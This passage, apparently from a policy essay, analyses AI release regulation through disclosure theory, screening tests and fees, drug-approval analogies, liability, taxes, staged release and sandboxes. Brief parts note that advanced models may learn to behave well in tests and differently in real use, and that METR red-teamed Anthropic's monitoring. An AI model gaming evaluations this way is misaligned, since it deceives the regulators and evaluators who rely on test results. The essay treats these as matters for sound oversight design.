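| Level of risk it would find unacceptable | 7 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Risk tests that others can repeat | 1 |

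Seven companies disclosed a threshold but only four published risk results at release, so for some models readers could see the limit but no measurement to compare with it. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results sell products, while risk results could increase liability and lead to lawsuits.

The theory suggests a further reason, which is that buyers of apples care how many are in the box, but an AI company's customers are usually not the people its model would harm. Most customers will pay more for a model that programs better and little or nothing for a lower θ. If outsiders reward safety only a fifth as strongly as before, a cost of 0.10 has the same effect as a cost of 0.50 did, and no developer in the example would publish. Unravelling depends on an audience that cares about safety and can act on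 it, such as an insurer, a court or a regulator that can refuse a release.

The four companies that published risk results include IBM, which put the total cost of a small Granite model at $10 million, but also Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable models in the world. Having the safest models therefore does not by itself explain who published. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised in their safety frameworks to test for dangerous capabilities, so outsiders would have noticed if they published nothing. A public promise to test raises outsiders' estimate of q, the probability that a developer has test results, and may encourage disclosure more than the wish to look safe does.

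The Index is a poor measure of catastrophic risk because its "risks" include bias and unreliability, and its models date from May 2025. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41, but this exaggerates the decline because 55 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the team had made several others stricter. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index report of April 2026 still relied on this edition.

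The drop in participation is a better sign that companies have become less open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that about 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. Either explanation may be true, and as long as such excuses are plausible, outsiders can't assume the worst about a silent company. The lowest scorers, xAI and Midjourney with 14 points each, therefore had little to fear from disclosing so little.

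### What disclosure laws change

Grossman distinguishes laws that forbid lying from laws that require disclosure. If evidence is free and everybody knows that the seller has it, a ban on lying is enough, because unravelling leads sellers to disclose voluntarily. A duty to disclose is useful where unravelling is incomplete, as it is in AI.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, contains both kinds of rule. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model they release, a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may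 redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

New York's RAISE Act follows a similar design. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

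SB 53 lets the developer choose the tests, decide how rigorously to test the model and set its own standard for an acceptable result. A developer that ran one weak test can summarise it truthfully. The law also sets no danger level above which release is illegal, so a developer may publish an alarming result and release the model the same day.

The better a compulsory disclosure law works, the more innocent silence looks, and the more a developer with terrible results can gain by breaking the law. In the earlier case, half of all developers have evidence and publishing is free. If the state fines developers it catches hiding evidence, and the expected fine is worth 0.10 on the safety scale, the cutoff falls from 0.41 to 0.32, so fewer developers hide bad results. To stop all of them, the expected fine has to reach 0.50. If nobody hides evidence, outsiders correctly assume that silent developers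 have none and rate them at the average of 0.50, so a developer whose safety is zero would gain 0.50 by staying silent. Because outsiders also rate developers without results more highly under the law, it gives developers a reason not to test.

SB 53 partly avoids this problem because it requires a report for every new frontier model. If the report is missing, outsiders can infer that the developer broke the law, whether or not it had any evidence. But the report itself can still be vague. Readers can respond as Grossman's buyers do, by assuming the worst that is consistent with the wording. If a company states only that its model did not reach the High level, readers should suppose that it came close, since a company with a wide margin would probably have mentioned it. This inference is weaker when the company has a good security reason to withhold the details, which is why the duty to justify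 redactions is valuable.

Companies may also ignore a duty to disclose. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. Four of the five summaries it reviewed met its standard, including some from small open-source teams, so writing an adequate one can't be very difficult.

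These companies could hardly claim to have no evidence, since each knows roughly what it trained its models on, so their silence is easier to interpret than silence about dangerous capabilities. It suggests that they expected publication to harm them more than breaking the rule would, perhaps because copyright holders were already suing AI developers over training data. Outsiders can learn very little about θ from this silence, because a company with a completely safe model would have had the same reason to keep quiet.

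## Screening developers with tests, audits and fees

A developer chooses which test results to publish and can avoid bad ones by not running the test. A regulator can get around this by having an outsider test every model before release. No such test is perfectly accurate, but charging developers to take the test makes it much more useful, because developers with dangerous models expect to fail and don't apply.

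### A test and a fee

In the running example, suppose a developer may release a model only if it passes an outside test. The pass rate is 90% for models with a danger level below 0.30 and 10% for those above 0.30.

If the test is free, every developer below 0.80 applies, since it has nothing to lose. Releasing all models below 0.30 would be worth 4.5 on average, and 90% of that is 4.05. The models between 0.30 and 0.80 make up half of the total. Their average danger level is 0.55, so releasing one brings an average net loss of 25, and releasing all of them would cost society 12.5. A tenth of them pass, which costs 1.25. The free test is therefore worth

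4.05 − 1.25 = 2.80.

The regulator could also charge a fee that it keeps whether the developer passes or fails. Excluding the fee, a developer's expected gain is its chance of passing multiplied by 20 − 25θ.

| Danger level θ | Gain from release | Chance of passing | Expected gain before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17.5 | 90% | 15.75 |
| Just below 0.30 | 12.5 | 90% | 11.25 |
| Just above 0.30 | 12.5 | 10% | 1.25 |
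| 0.50 | 7.5 | 10% | 0.75 |

Any fee between 1.25 and 11.25 deters all developers above 0.30 and none below. The value rises to 4.05, and the only remaining loss comes from safe models that fail by mistake. This figure treats the fee as a transfer from the developer to the treasury.

If developers instead have to spend the money on staff time and computing, society loses it. Only the 30% of developers below the cutoff apply, so a real cost of F lowers the value by 0.3F. The value is 3.675 at a cost of 1.25 and 0.675 at a cost of 11.25. If the cost is above about 4.17, deterring bad applicants this way is worse than giving everybody a free test.

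A charge of 12.5 on every release, without a test, would also produce a cutoff at 0.30, because only developers below that level gain more than 12.5. But the charge has to be exactly right, since a charge of 10 would move the cutoff to 0.40. A charge alone would also fail to separate safe from dangerous models if developers bore none of the harm, while a test with any fee between 2 and 18 would still work.

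Real tests do not distinguish so sharply between a model at 0.29 and one at 0.31. Suppose instead that the chance of passing is 1 − θ, which falls steadily from 100% to zero. If this test is free, its value is −0.53, which is worse than a ban. With a fee of 8.75, only developers below 0.30 apply, and the value is again 4.05. The regulator doesn't need to get the fee exactly right, because at a fee of 5, developers up to 0.44 apply and the value is still about 3.4. So a test that is too inaccurate to rely on alone can work quite well if developers have to pay to take it.

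### Lessons from drug trials

Economists and statisticians developed this idea for medicines. In the model of Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, a company knows whether its drug works, pays c for a trial and gains b if the regulator approves the drug. A company with a useless drug stays away if its chance of approval is below

c/b.

The same condition applies in the AI example. Just above 0.30, the chance of passing is 0.10 and the gain from release is 12.5, so the fee must exceed 1.25.

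Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, uses deterrence to explain why regulators traditionally limit the chance of approving a useless drug, often to 5%, and only then consider the chance of rejecting a good one. If regulators were simply balancing the two errors, a 5% limit would make sense only if they considered harm from bad approvals about 102 times as important as equally large losses from wrong refusals. Deterring companies from testing useless drugs is a more plausible reason for a strict limit. Tetenov calculates that for an average Phase III trial (the large trial before approval), a limit of about 15% is strict enough to do this.

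*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a test's ability to deter companies with ineffective drugs depends on the profits from approval. In its example, a trial costs $10 million, and the regulator approves 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs in trials for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the test's error rates are the same.

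They also calculate what a company could expect from testing a placebo under simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total.

| What the company must show | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected gain if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
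| Success in one trial, at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | about zero | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The FDA usually requires more evidence than the last row shows, but Bates and colleagues note that it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

The cost of testing probably deters almost no AI developers. Suppose release is worth $10 billion to a developer, a test costs $10 million and a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of passing. The developer of a dangerous model can then expect to gain almost $1 billion by applying. To deter it, the regulator would have to reduce the chance of a wrong pass to below 0.1% or charge an application fee of about $1 billion.

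Such a fee would also keep out a small company with a safe model worth $500 million. A deposit that the developer loses only if its model fails would be less likely to keep out safe models. The deposit must be about $1.1 billion to deter the developer of the dangerous model. The small company would have only a 10% chance of losing it, so its expected loss would be about $110 million, against an expected gain of $450 million. It would still have to borrow the money for the deposit.

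Bates and colleagues prove a more general result. In their model, the regulator offers a menu of licences, each stating how much the company may earn for each possible test result. If the regulator has no idea how many applicants are bad, a menu gives it the best guarantee exactly when no bad applicant can expect to earn back the cost of the trial.

Such a licence can be built from a measure of evidence called an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 if the product is bad. In the running example, a safe model is nine times as likely to pass as a dangerous one and a ninth as likely to fail. If the regulator lets a developer earn nine times its fee after a pass and a ninth of the fee after a failure, a dangerous model earns on average

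0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1

times the fee, so its developer gains nothing by applying. A safe model earns 8.1 times the fee on average.

The guarantee is most valuable when bad products are plentiful. Tetenov argues that anyone can invent thousands of useless proposals, and that a regulator whose rules deter such proposals can't see how many there are. His argument is less convincing for frontier AI models, which are very expensive to train. A regulator that believes dangerous models are rare might accept some bad applicants in exchange for fewer wrong refusals. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) studies this trade-off and chooses the pass mark that minimises a combination of the two errors.

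Strict standards can also discourage research. In *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani 2019), neither the company nor the regulator knows at first whether a product is good, and both see the results as the company pays for more tests. Suppose a good product benefits the public by 30 and a bad one harms it by 70. A regulator that had to decide immediately would approve the product if it were at least 70% likely to be good. If the regulator can wait for more evidence at the company's expense, it demands more than 70%, and companies give up early on products that might have been good. A regulator that can commit to a standard in advance chooses a more lenient one, which benefits both sides.

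Henry and Ottaviani also find that if research is expensive enough, society does best by letting the company decide when to stop testing and request approval. AI tests cost little compared with the profits, so their cost is a weak reason to leave this decision to the company. The delay they cause could be a stronger reason.

### Which rules a test can enforce

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* identifies which rules a regulator can't enforce through entry fees and licences, whatever fee it sets. An AI provider pays the fee and chooses a licence, which sets the most it may earn for each possible piece of test evidence, up to a cap. The goal is a "perfect market outcome", in which every provider that breaks the rule stays out because it can't expect to recover the fee, and every provider that meets the rule can expect a profit from at least one licence.

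The main theorem is that this is possible exactly when the patterns of evidence that break the rule form a closed, convex set, known as a *credal set*. "Closed" roughly means that borderline cases count as violations, and "convex" means that any random mixture of two violations is also a violation.

A rule might require a model to answer correctly at least 60% of the time for each of two groups of users. Model A is right 90% of the time for the first group and 40% for the second, and model B does the reverse, so both break the rule. A company that sends each question to A or B with equal probability is right 65% of the time for both groups, so it meets the rule. If a licence depends on one randomly drawn answer, the company can expect to earn the average of what A and B would earn alone. A fee that neither A nor B could recover would therefore keep out this company too, even though it meets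 the rule. Any licence that is profitable for the company would also be profitable for A or B.

Checklists usually have this problem, because a provider that fails any single item breaks the rule. The regulator can ban the mixtures too, which excludes some providers that meet the rule, or it can instead limit a weighted average, which meets the theorem's condition. The danger level θ is an average, so in principle a regulator can enforce a cutoff on it. But AI companies' safety frameworks are checklists, because they set separate limits for biology, cybersecurity and other areas.

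Banning mixtures seems sensible for dangerous capabilities. A service that sent half its requests to a model dangerous in biology and half to one dangerous in cybersecurity might have acceptable average scores in both, but an attacker could keep asking until the right model answered.

The paper's three experiments support the theory on a small scale. In a simulation, a provider mixed three forbidden patterns of evidence in equal parts. A regulator that compared the mixture with each pattern separately gave the provider a profitable licence, while one that also banned mixtures kept the provider out.

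The second experiment used photographs of land birds and waterbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. A model trained in the ordinary way often relied on the background, which the rule forbade. A second model, trained to do well on its worst group of images, relied on it less. With an entry fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the second model's licence rose to the cap, while the ordinary model never recovered its fee. The difference came mainly from the hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

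The third experiment simulated a fairness rule that allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups' rates of positive predictions. Providers entered only if their gap was about 0.45 or less, so the test kept out some that met the rule.

None of these experiments involved a frontier model or a dangerous capability. The theory also assumes that the provider knows how its model will perform and that the evidence reflects how the model behaves in use, but a developer can try to make that evidence misleading.

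### A choice of rules

A regulator can also offer several sets of rules and learn from the developer's choice. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) applies this idea to tests. The applicant reports how promising its proposal is, and the report determines the pass mark, the cost of the experiment and the reward. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) looks for contracts that also lead applicants to state honestly, before the experiment, how large an effect they expect.

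In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the economist Roland Fryer proposes giving AI companies a choice. A company could open itself fully to a certified auditor and get light rules, or it could refuse the audit and accept strict liability, which means paying for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. Fryer expects companies with something to hide to choose liability.

In the running example, suppose the audit is the original test with a fee of 5. A developer that passes still pays for a quarter of the harm. Under strict liability there is no test, but the developer pays for all the harm and gains 20 − 100θ. Developers then choose between the two as follows.

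| Danger level | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.09 | Strict liability |
| 0.09 to 0.30 | Audit |
| Above 0.30 | Neither, so no release |

The average value is about 4.28, better than the 4.05 from the audit alone, because the safest developers avoid the audit and so no longer risk failing it by mistake. They avoid it because they would have little harm to pay for.

Fryer's prediction fits better when profits differ. Suppose a model at 0.75 brings society a benefit of 90, of which 80 is profit. Its developer gains 5 under strict liability and only about 1 from attempting the audit, so it chooses liability and releases the model, at a net gain to society of 15. A single cutoff at 0.30 would have blocked the release. The menu therefore helps with the dual-use problem, but a regulator can't infer from a refused audit alone that a model is dangerous. The result also assumes that the developer can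 pay for 75 units of harm.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a related bargain in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify AI developers that volunteered. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This protection would attract applicants, but could attract the wrong ones too. If certification removed a developer's whole share of the harm, even developers above 0.80 would want to take the test. Without a fee, the value of the test would fall from 2.80 to 1.60. Stronger legal protection therefore requires a more accurate or more expensive test.

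### How well drug approval fits AI

Drug regulators require testing and can refuse to approve a product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this combination approval regulation. They conclude that the conditions for applying it to frontier AI might not exist yet, but do not rule it out.

Carpenter and Ezell's most serious objection is that the risks of AI are hard to measure. Liver damage from a drug is well-defined, and doctors know how to detect it and how common it is, but nobody has comparable statistics for catastrophes caused by AI. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of financial firms before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

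This objection is stronger for some risks than for others. In the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, testers can count how many steps a model completes, which measures cyber capability reasonably well but doesn't measure harm. It is much harder to test whether a model will one day act against its developer's wishes.

It is also unclear what the regulator would approve, because an AI model, unlike a drug molecule, can be changed after the test when a developer or customer fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. A regulator could demand a new test after any large change, but somebody would have to define "large". Even an unreleased model can do harm if thieves steal its weights, whereas a drug that fails its tests and is never sold harms few people.

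Approval regulation also requires the regulator to know that a test has taken place. US drug developers must register the drugs they study in people, and hospitals, insurers and statisticians can notice a trial. But a software company can test a model without anyone outside knowing. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that data centre owners could at least detect large training runs.

Choosing the test is also difficult. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements quickly, while leaving the standards to industry takes decisions about values away from democratically accountable bodies. They propose markets in which AI companies must buy regulatory services from private providers. Unless the government supervises these providers closely, companies will look for lenient ones.

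In the running example, suppose the developer of a dangerous model may take five independent tests and submit only the best result. The chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so the lowest fee that deters the developer rises from 1.25 to about 5.1. Charging the fee for every attempt solves the problem if the regulator knows about all of them. A similar problem arises when drug researchers change a trial as results arrive, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach of Bates and colleagues to such trials.

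A developer can also train its model to pass. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in real use. If tuning raises a dangerous model's chance of passing from 10% to 60%, only fees between 7.5 and 11.25 still work. If it raises the chance to 90%, the test no longer distinguishes between models. Testers can make tuning harder by keeping their questions secret and choosing them after training ends. They can also examine the model's training and internal workings, but this requires much more access than a customer has.

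Drug regulation also gives reasons to be more optimistic. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies need approval for a steady stream of new products, so they have a strong interest in the regulator's good opinion. AI companies release models even more often. Drug approval also developed slowly. The US law of 1906 allowed the government to act only against products already on the market. Safety data became compulsory in 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed about 106 people, and proof of effectiveness followed in 1962. Lawmakers could improve AI regulation gradually too, although Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that society might not recover from the first disaster.

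### Who can stop a release

Most outside testers of AI models can't refuse a release, so their testing isn't approval regulation. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation and can publish what it finds, but it doesn't license them. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report certain test results to the government but didn't make release depend on them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

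The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by evaluating a model itself, requiring the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and imposing fines. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so it will usually act afterwards, which is too late if the developer has published the weights.

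Some rules require companies to use outside evaluators or auditors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models obliges its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's safety provisions, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). An annual audit can reveal that a company broke the rules, but it may do so months after the company released the model.

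Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside the companies, with the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work on site. In March 2026, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, the first such assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

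This access fell short on the second visit, when the evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement.

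Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months. If the company does not fix a serious problem, evaluators should take it to the board or another oversight body, and to the government if nothing else works. The proposal focuses on companies' internal use of AI, so it would also cover models that never reach a release threshold. Embedded evaluators could make tests more accurate and harder to manipulate, but the proposal would not let them block a release themselves.

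A critical report can still affect the developer's decision if somebody reacts to it, much as the loss from a broken promise does. Suppose that evaluators in the running example publish their findings after release and correctly identify 90% of models above 0.30 as too dangerous. If a bad report costs the developer 10 in lost customers or higher insurance premiums, the developer's own cutoff falls from 0.80 to 0.44, and the average value to society is about 3.5, not counting the loss from the report.

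## Liability, taxes and staged release

Courts can also change a developer's decision by making it pay for harm after release. The developer knows θ, so it can estimate what it will owe and use that estimate when deciding, without anyone else having to learn θ. A court only has to assess harm that has already happened.

### How much liability

In the running example, raising χ, the share of the harm that the developer bears, from 0.25 to 2/3 lowers the developer's cutoff from 0.80 to the social cutoff of 0.30. The average value to society rises from −8 to 4.5 without any test or fee.

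Making the developer pay for all the harm goes slightly too far. At χ = 1, the developer's cutoff is 0.20, so it withholds models between 0.20 and 0.30 that society would want released, because it pays for the whole harm but receives only 20 of the 30 units of benefit. A subsidy of 10 for each release would correct this, but a government would struggle to justify paying AI companies to release models. The loss from setting χ too high is also small, as the value at χ = 1 is still 4. Setting χ too low by the same amount, at 1/3, reduces the value to zero. A court or legislature unsure of the right share should therefore err on the high side.

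*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. AI developers know more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. The possibility that a developer could not pay for the harm, or would escape a lawsuit, favours regulation.

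A company with assets of 500 is liable for all harm from a model at θ = 0.50. If release is certain to cause a loss of 50, the company expects to pay 50 and withholds the model. If release instead carries a 1% chance of a loss of 5,000, the expected harm is still 50, but the company can pay at most 500. It expects to pay only 5 and releases the model. Liability is therefore weakest against rare disasters, which are the main reason for having a release threshold. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed injurers who, like this company, cannot fully pay what a court orders.

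Victims may also be unable to trace the harm to a particular model. A company hit by a cyberattack will seldom know which AI model, if any, helped the attacker. If victims can trace only a third of the harm, a developer that is liable for all of it in theory has a χ of 1/3 in practice. Courts could triple the damages in the cases they see, but that would also triple the sums a developer must be able to pay.

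Liability is still worth using despite these weaknesses. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. The same is true in the running example. If the law can raise χ only to 0.40, liability alone is worth 2.5, and the free outside test described earlier is worth 2.80 alone. Together they are worth 3.85, because liability keeps developers above 0.50 from applying and the test stops nine in ten of the dangerous models that remain.

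### When the developer is honestly mistaken

Liability influences release decisions through the developer's own estimate of the harm. If a developer is honest but too optimistic, and believes its models are half as dangerous as they are, a χ of 2/3 leads it to release everything up to a true danger level of 0.60, and the average value is zero.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build their model around such disagreements. It has one developer, N households and two periods. The product is worth u to each household that uses it, and each user does a little harm to every household. Nobody knows how much. Selling to µ₁ users in the first period produces public information about the harm with probability

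π(µ₁) = (µ₁/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users at which information becomes certain. The exponent α is below 1, so the first few users are the most informative. In the second period, the developer either sells to everyone or withdraws the product. The first period has weight 1 − β and the second has weight β.

Let H be the harm that one household expects from one user. The developer sells to everybody immediately if χH ≤ u, using its own estimate of H. Society wants this only if (N + χ)H ≤ u, using its higher estimate. (Here χ compares the developer's suffering with that of a single household, so it is tiny next to N.) If immediate release is not worthwhile, it is best to run a beta test first. The best number of test users is

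µ₁ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of κ. The ratio Λ divides the expected gain from being able to decide with better information later by the expected loss from one more user now. A developer that ignores harm to others and is optimistic about its size overestimates Λ, so it tests on too many people or skips the test.

We can adapt the running example to show the sizes involved. Suppose nobody, including the developer, knows θ at first, and a successful beta test reveals it to everyone. A test on a fraction m of all users succeeds with probability √m. The second period counts four times as much as the first. The developer can charge users the full value of the product, so it collects the whole benefit of 30, and it bears none of the harm unless the law requires it to.

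Releasing an unknown model brings society an expected loss of 20 per period, since the expected harm is 50. Knowing θ is worth 4.5 per period, the value of the social cutoff. Society's total gain from the test is therefore

−20m + 4 × 4.5 × √m,

which is highest at m = 0.2025, or about 20% of users, where it equals 4.05. Now suppose that half of all developers share society's expectations, while the other half are optimists who expect θ to lie between 0 and 0.50.

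| Rule | First-period users, realistic developer | First-period users, optimistic developer | Average value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100% | 100% | −100 |
| Liability for all realised harm | 20% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Tax equal to the harm that the regulator expects | 20% | 81% | 2.0 |
| Best single tax rate in the first period | 7% | 29% | 3.6 |
| Limit on users, then approval or withdrawal | 20% | 20% | 4.05 |

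### Why the taxes miss

Economists call a tax equal to the harm done to others a *Pigouvian tax*. One of the two versions that Guerreiro and colleagues consider is an ex-post tax, which equals the harm that actually occurs and so works like perfect liability. If the developer and society have the same beliefs, this tax leads the developer to choose the right test and make the right decision afterwards. But the optimistic developer in the example expects to pay only 25 in tax on a full release that earns 30, so it skips the test and sells to everyone.

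An ex-ante tax equals the harm the regulator expects, here 50 for a full release, and the developer has to pay it whatever the developer itself believes. The optimist now runs a test, but makes it far too large. It expects the model to turn out safe and profitable, so it values information at 9 per period rather than 4.5 and is willing to lose more money in the first period to get it.

The regulator could correct this with a surcharge on optimists. In the example, the right surcharge is 18√m, which cancels the excess value they place on information. But the regulator would have to know who the optimists are, and an optimist can avoid the surcharge by claiming to be as worried as everyone else. If the regulator cannot see beliefs, it can at best set one rate for all developers, which leads the realistic developer to test on too few users and the optimist on too many.

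The two-stage rule avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what the developer believes. The regulator uses its own estimate to decide whether the product may go to everybody or only to a limited number of test users. After the test, it approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. In the example, both kinds of developer would like to sell to more users than the 20% limit allows, so both sell to exactly 20%. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the rule achieves the social optimum in their model.

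They compare the rule with linear taxes, which charge the same rate for every user. Their appendix describes a tax that works just as well as the rule by taking all of the developer's revenue unless it sells to exactly the right number of users. This tax is in effect a user limit, so their argument for limits over taxes applies only to taxes with a constant rate.

Limited liability makes the taxes less effective. If a developer never has to pay more than its revenue, the ex-post tax fails even when everybody agrees about the risk. The ex-ante tax still leads to the right final decision, but it makes the test too large, because a developer that already loses all its first-period revenue to the tax loses nothing more by adding users. The two-stage rule still works. Guerreiro and colleagues also mention compulsory insurance as a remedy, but note that major insurers have been trying to exclude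 AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

### What the two-stage rule takes for granted

The rule works only if the regulator can stop the product after the test. If it can't, the best policy in the model is to permit products whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the rest. In the example that means a ban, and the gain of 4.05 disappears. Published weights can't be recalled, but a developer can run the test through hosted access and publish the weights only in the second stage. It is harder to deal with harm that starts during the test and continues after it, such as stolen data or malware that test users have already written.

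The test result must also be public. If only the developer sees it, a developer that bears none of the harm will always report that the model is safe, and the regulator can't rely on that report. The test then costs 20m and the regulator learns nothing from it, so a ban is better. In practice, the regulator or someone it trusts has to run the test or see the raw records. A short test on a limited group will also miss many dangers, particularly if the users are carefully chosen and have no wish to misuse the model.

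The third assumption is that the regulator's beliefs are right, since Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by society's expectations. If the optimist is right instead and θ lies between 0 and 0.50, immediate release is worth 41 over the two periods. The regulator's 20% test yields only about 17, because more than half the time it reveals nothing and the regulator keeps the AI model off the market. When the regulator is right, the two-stage rule beats full liability by only about 6 for an optimistic developer. A regulator that took the optimist's view seriously would permit a larger test, so the size of the test should reflect how unsure the regulator is. A real weakness of the economic model is that each side's beliefs are fixed and neither learns from the other's disagreement.

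In the main problem that Guerreiro and colleagues study, neither the developer nor the regulator knows the harm, and the beta test creates information that nobody had. They accept that liability does well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides broadly agree. This fits the running example, where liability with χ = 2/3 achieves the optimum. They suggest that liability's strength in such cases may help explain why the United States has relied mainly on liability, while Europe has adopted bans, sandboxes and other direct limits.

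If the developer does know θ, a staged release can be used to screen developers. In the earlier example, the developer earns 20 per period and bears a quarter of the harm. With the same 20% test, every developer with θ below 0.80 wants to take part, including those that expect to be stopped later, because they profit from the test users in the meantime. The value is about 6.5. But a developer with θ just above 0.30 gains only about 2.5 from the first stage, while one just below 0.30 expects about 25 from both stages. An entry fee of 5 therefore keeps out every dangerous model and raises the value to about 9. This works only if the regulator refuses full release whenever the test reveals nothing, even though by then it has good reason to think that every applicant is safe.

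### Sandboxes with moving limits

A *regulatory sandbox* is a limited trial under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). It let financial companies try new products with temporary relief from some rules, and countries such as Singapore and Australia soon copied the idea. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Relief from rules attracts companies only if the rules would otherwise hold them back, so a developer already free to release its model has little reason to enter a voluntary sandbox.

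Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, give a theoretical argument for sandboxes that doesn't require public test results. In their model, a developer advances a technology in steps that can't be undone, which could mean more research or wider deployment, and learns privately about the harm along the way. The regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned, how fast it learns, or whether it can learn at all. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer's learning process is.

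The answer is a fixed entry fee and a hard limit on development, with no further tax below the limit. The developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would. So if bad news makes the developer stop before the limit, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too, and a tax on each step would only distort that decision. At the limit, the developer has to stop, however good it says its news is.

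A tax that rises steadily with development has no such limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that its worst case can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the developer gains 20 from the next expansion if nothing goes wrong and loses 100 in a disaster, while society gains 30 or loses 1,000. The developer expands if it puts the chance of disaster below about 17%, but society would want it to expand only below about 3%. A developer whose private evidence keeps the chance at 10% will expand again and again, and each step without a disaster seems to justify the next. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. It is a serious concern for AI because a company could release many models without a catastrophe and still know very little about the chance of one.

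A permanent limit would block good technologies along with bad ones. When the regulator also learns, the limit that gives the best guarantee changes only with the regulator's own beliefs. If it changed with the developer's reports, the developer would always report good news. A regulator that depends on company summaries should therefore be slower to raise the limit than one with its own testers. The approach is very cautious because it is designed for the worst way the developer might learn, so a regulator with some idea of how companies test their models could probably allow more.

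### A head start for defenders

In the models so far, a first stage is useful because someone learns from it. It can also give defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the AI model. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, object that companies' safety frameworks cover only whether to deploy a model, not who should get it first. In their game, an AI company chooses how many weeks defenders may use a new model before attackers can. It can also release the model to everyone at once or withhold it from both sides.

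Defenders and attackers then race over each software flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find it and then write, test and ship a repair. About a ninth of all machines install the repair each week after it ships. Once the repair is out, the attacker can also study it to identify the flaw. Each side attempts one step a week, and the chance of success depends on its AI model. Landolt and colleagues' estimates of these chances imply the following average times for a single flaw, excluding attacks based on a published repair.

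| Models in use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a repair |
|---|---|---|
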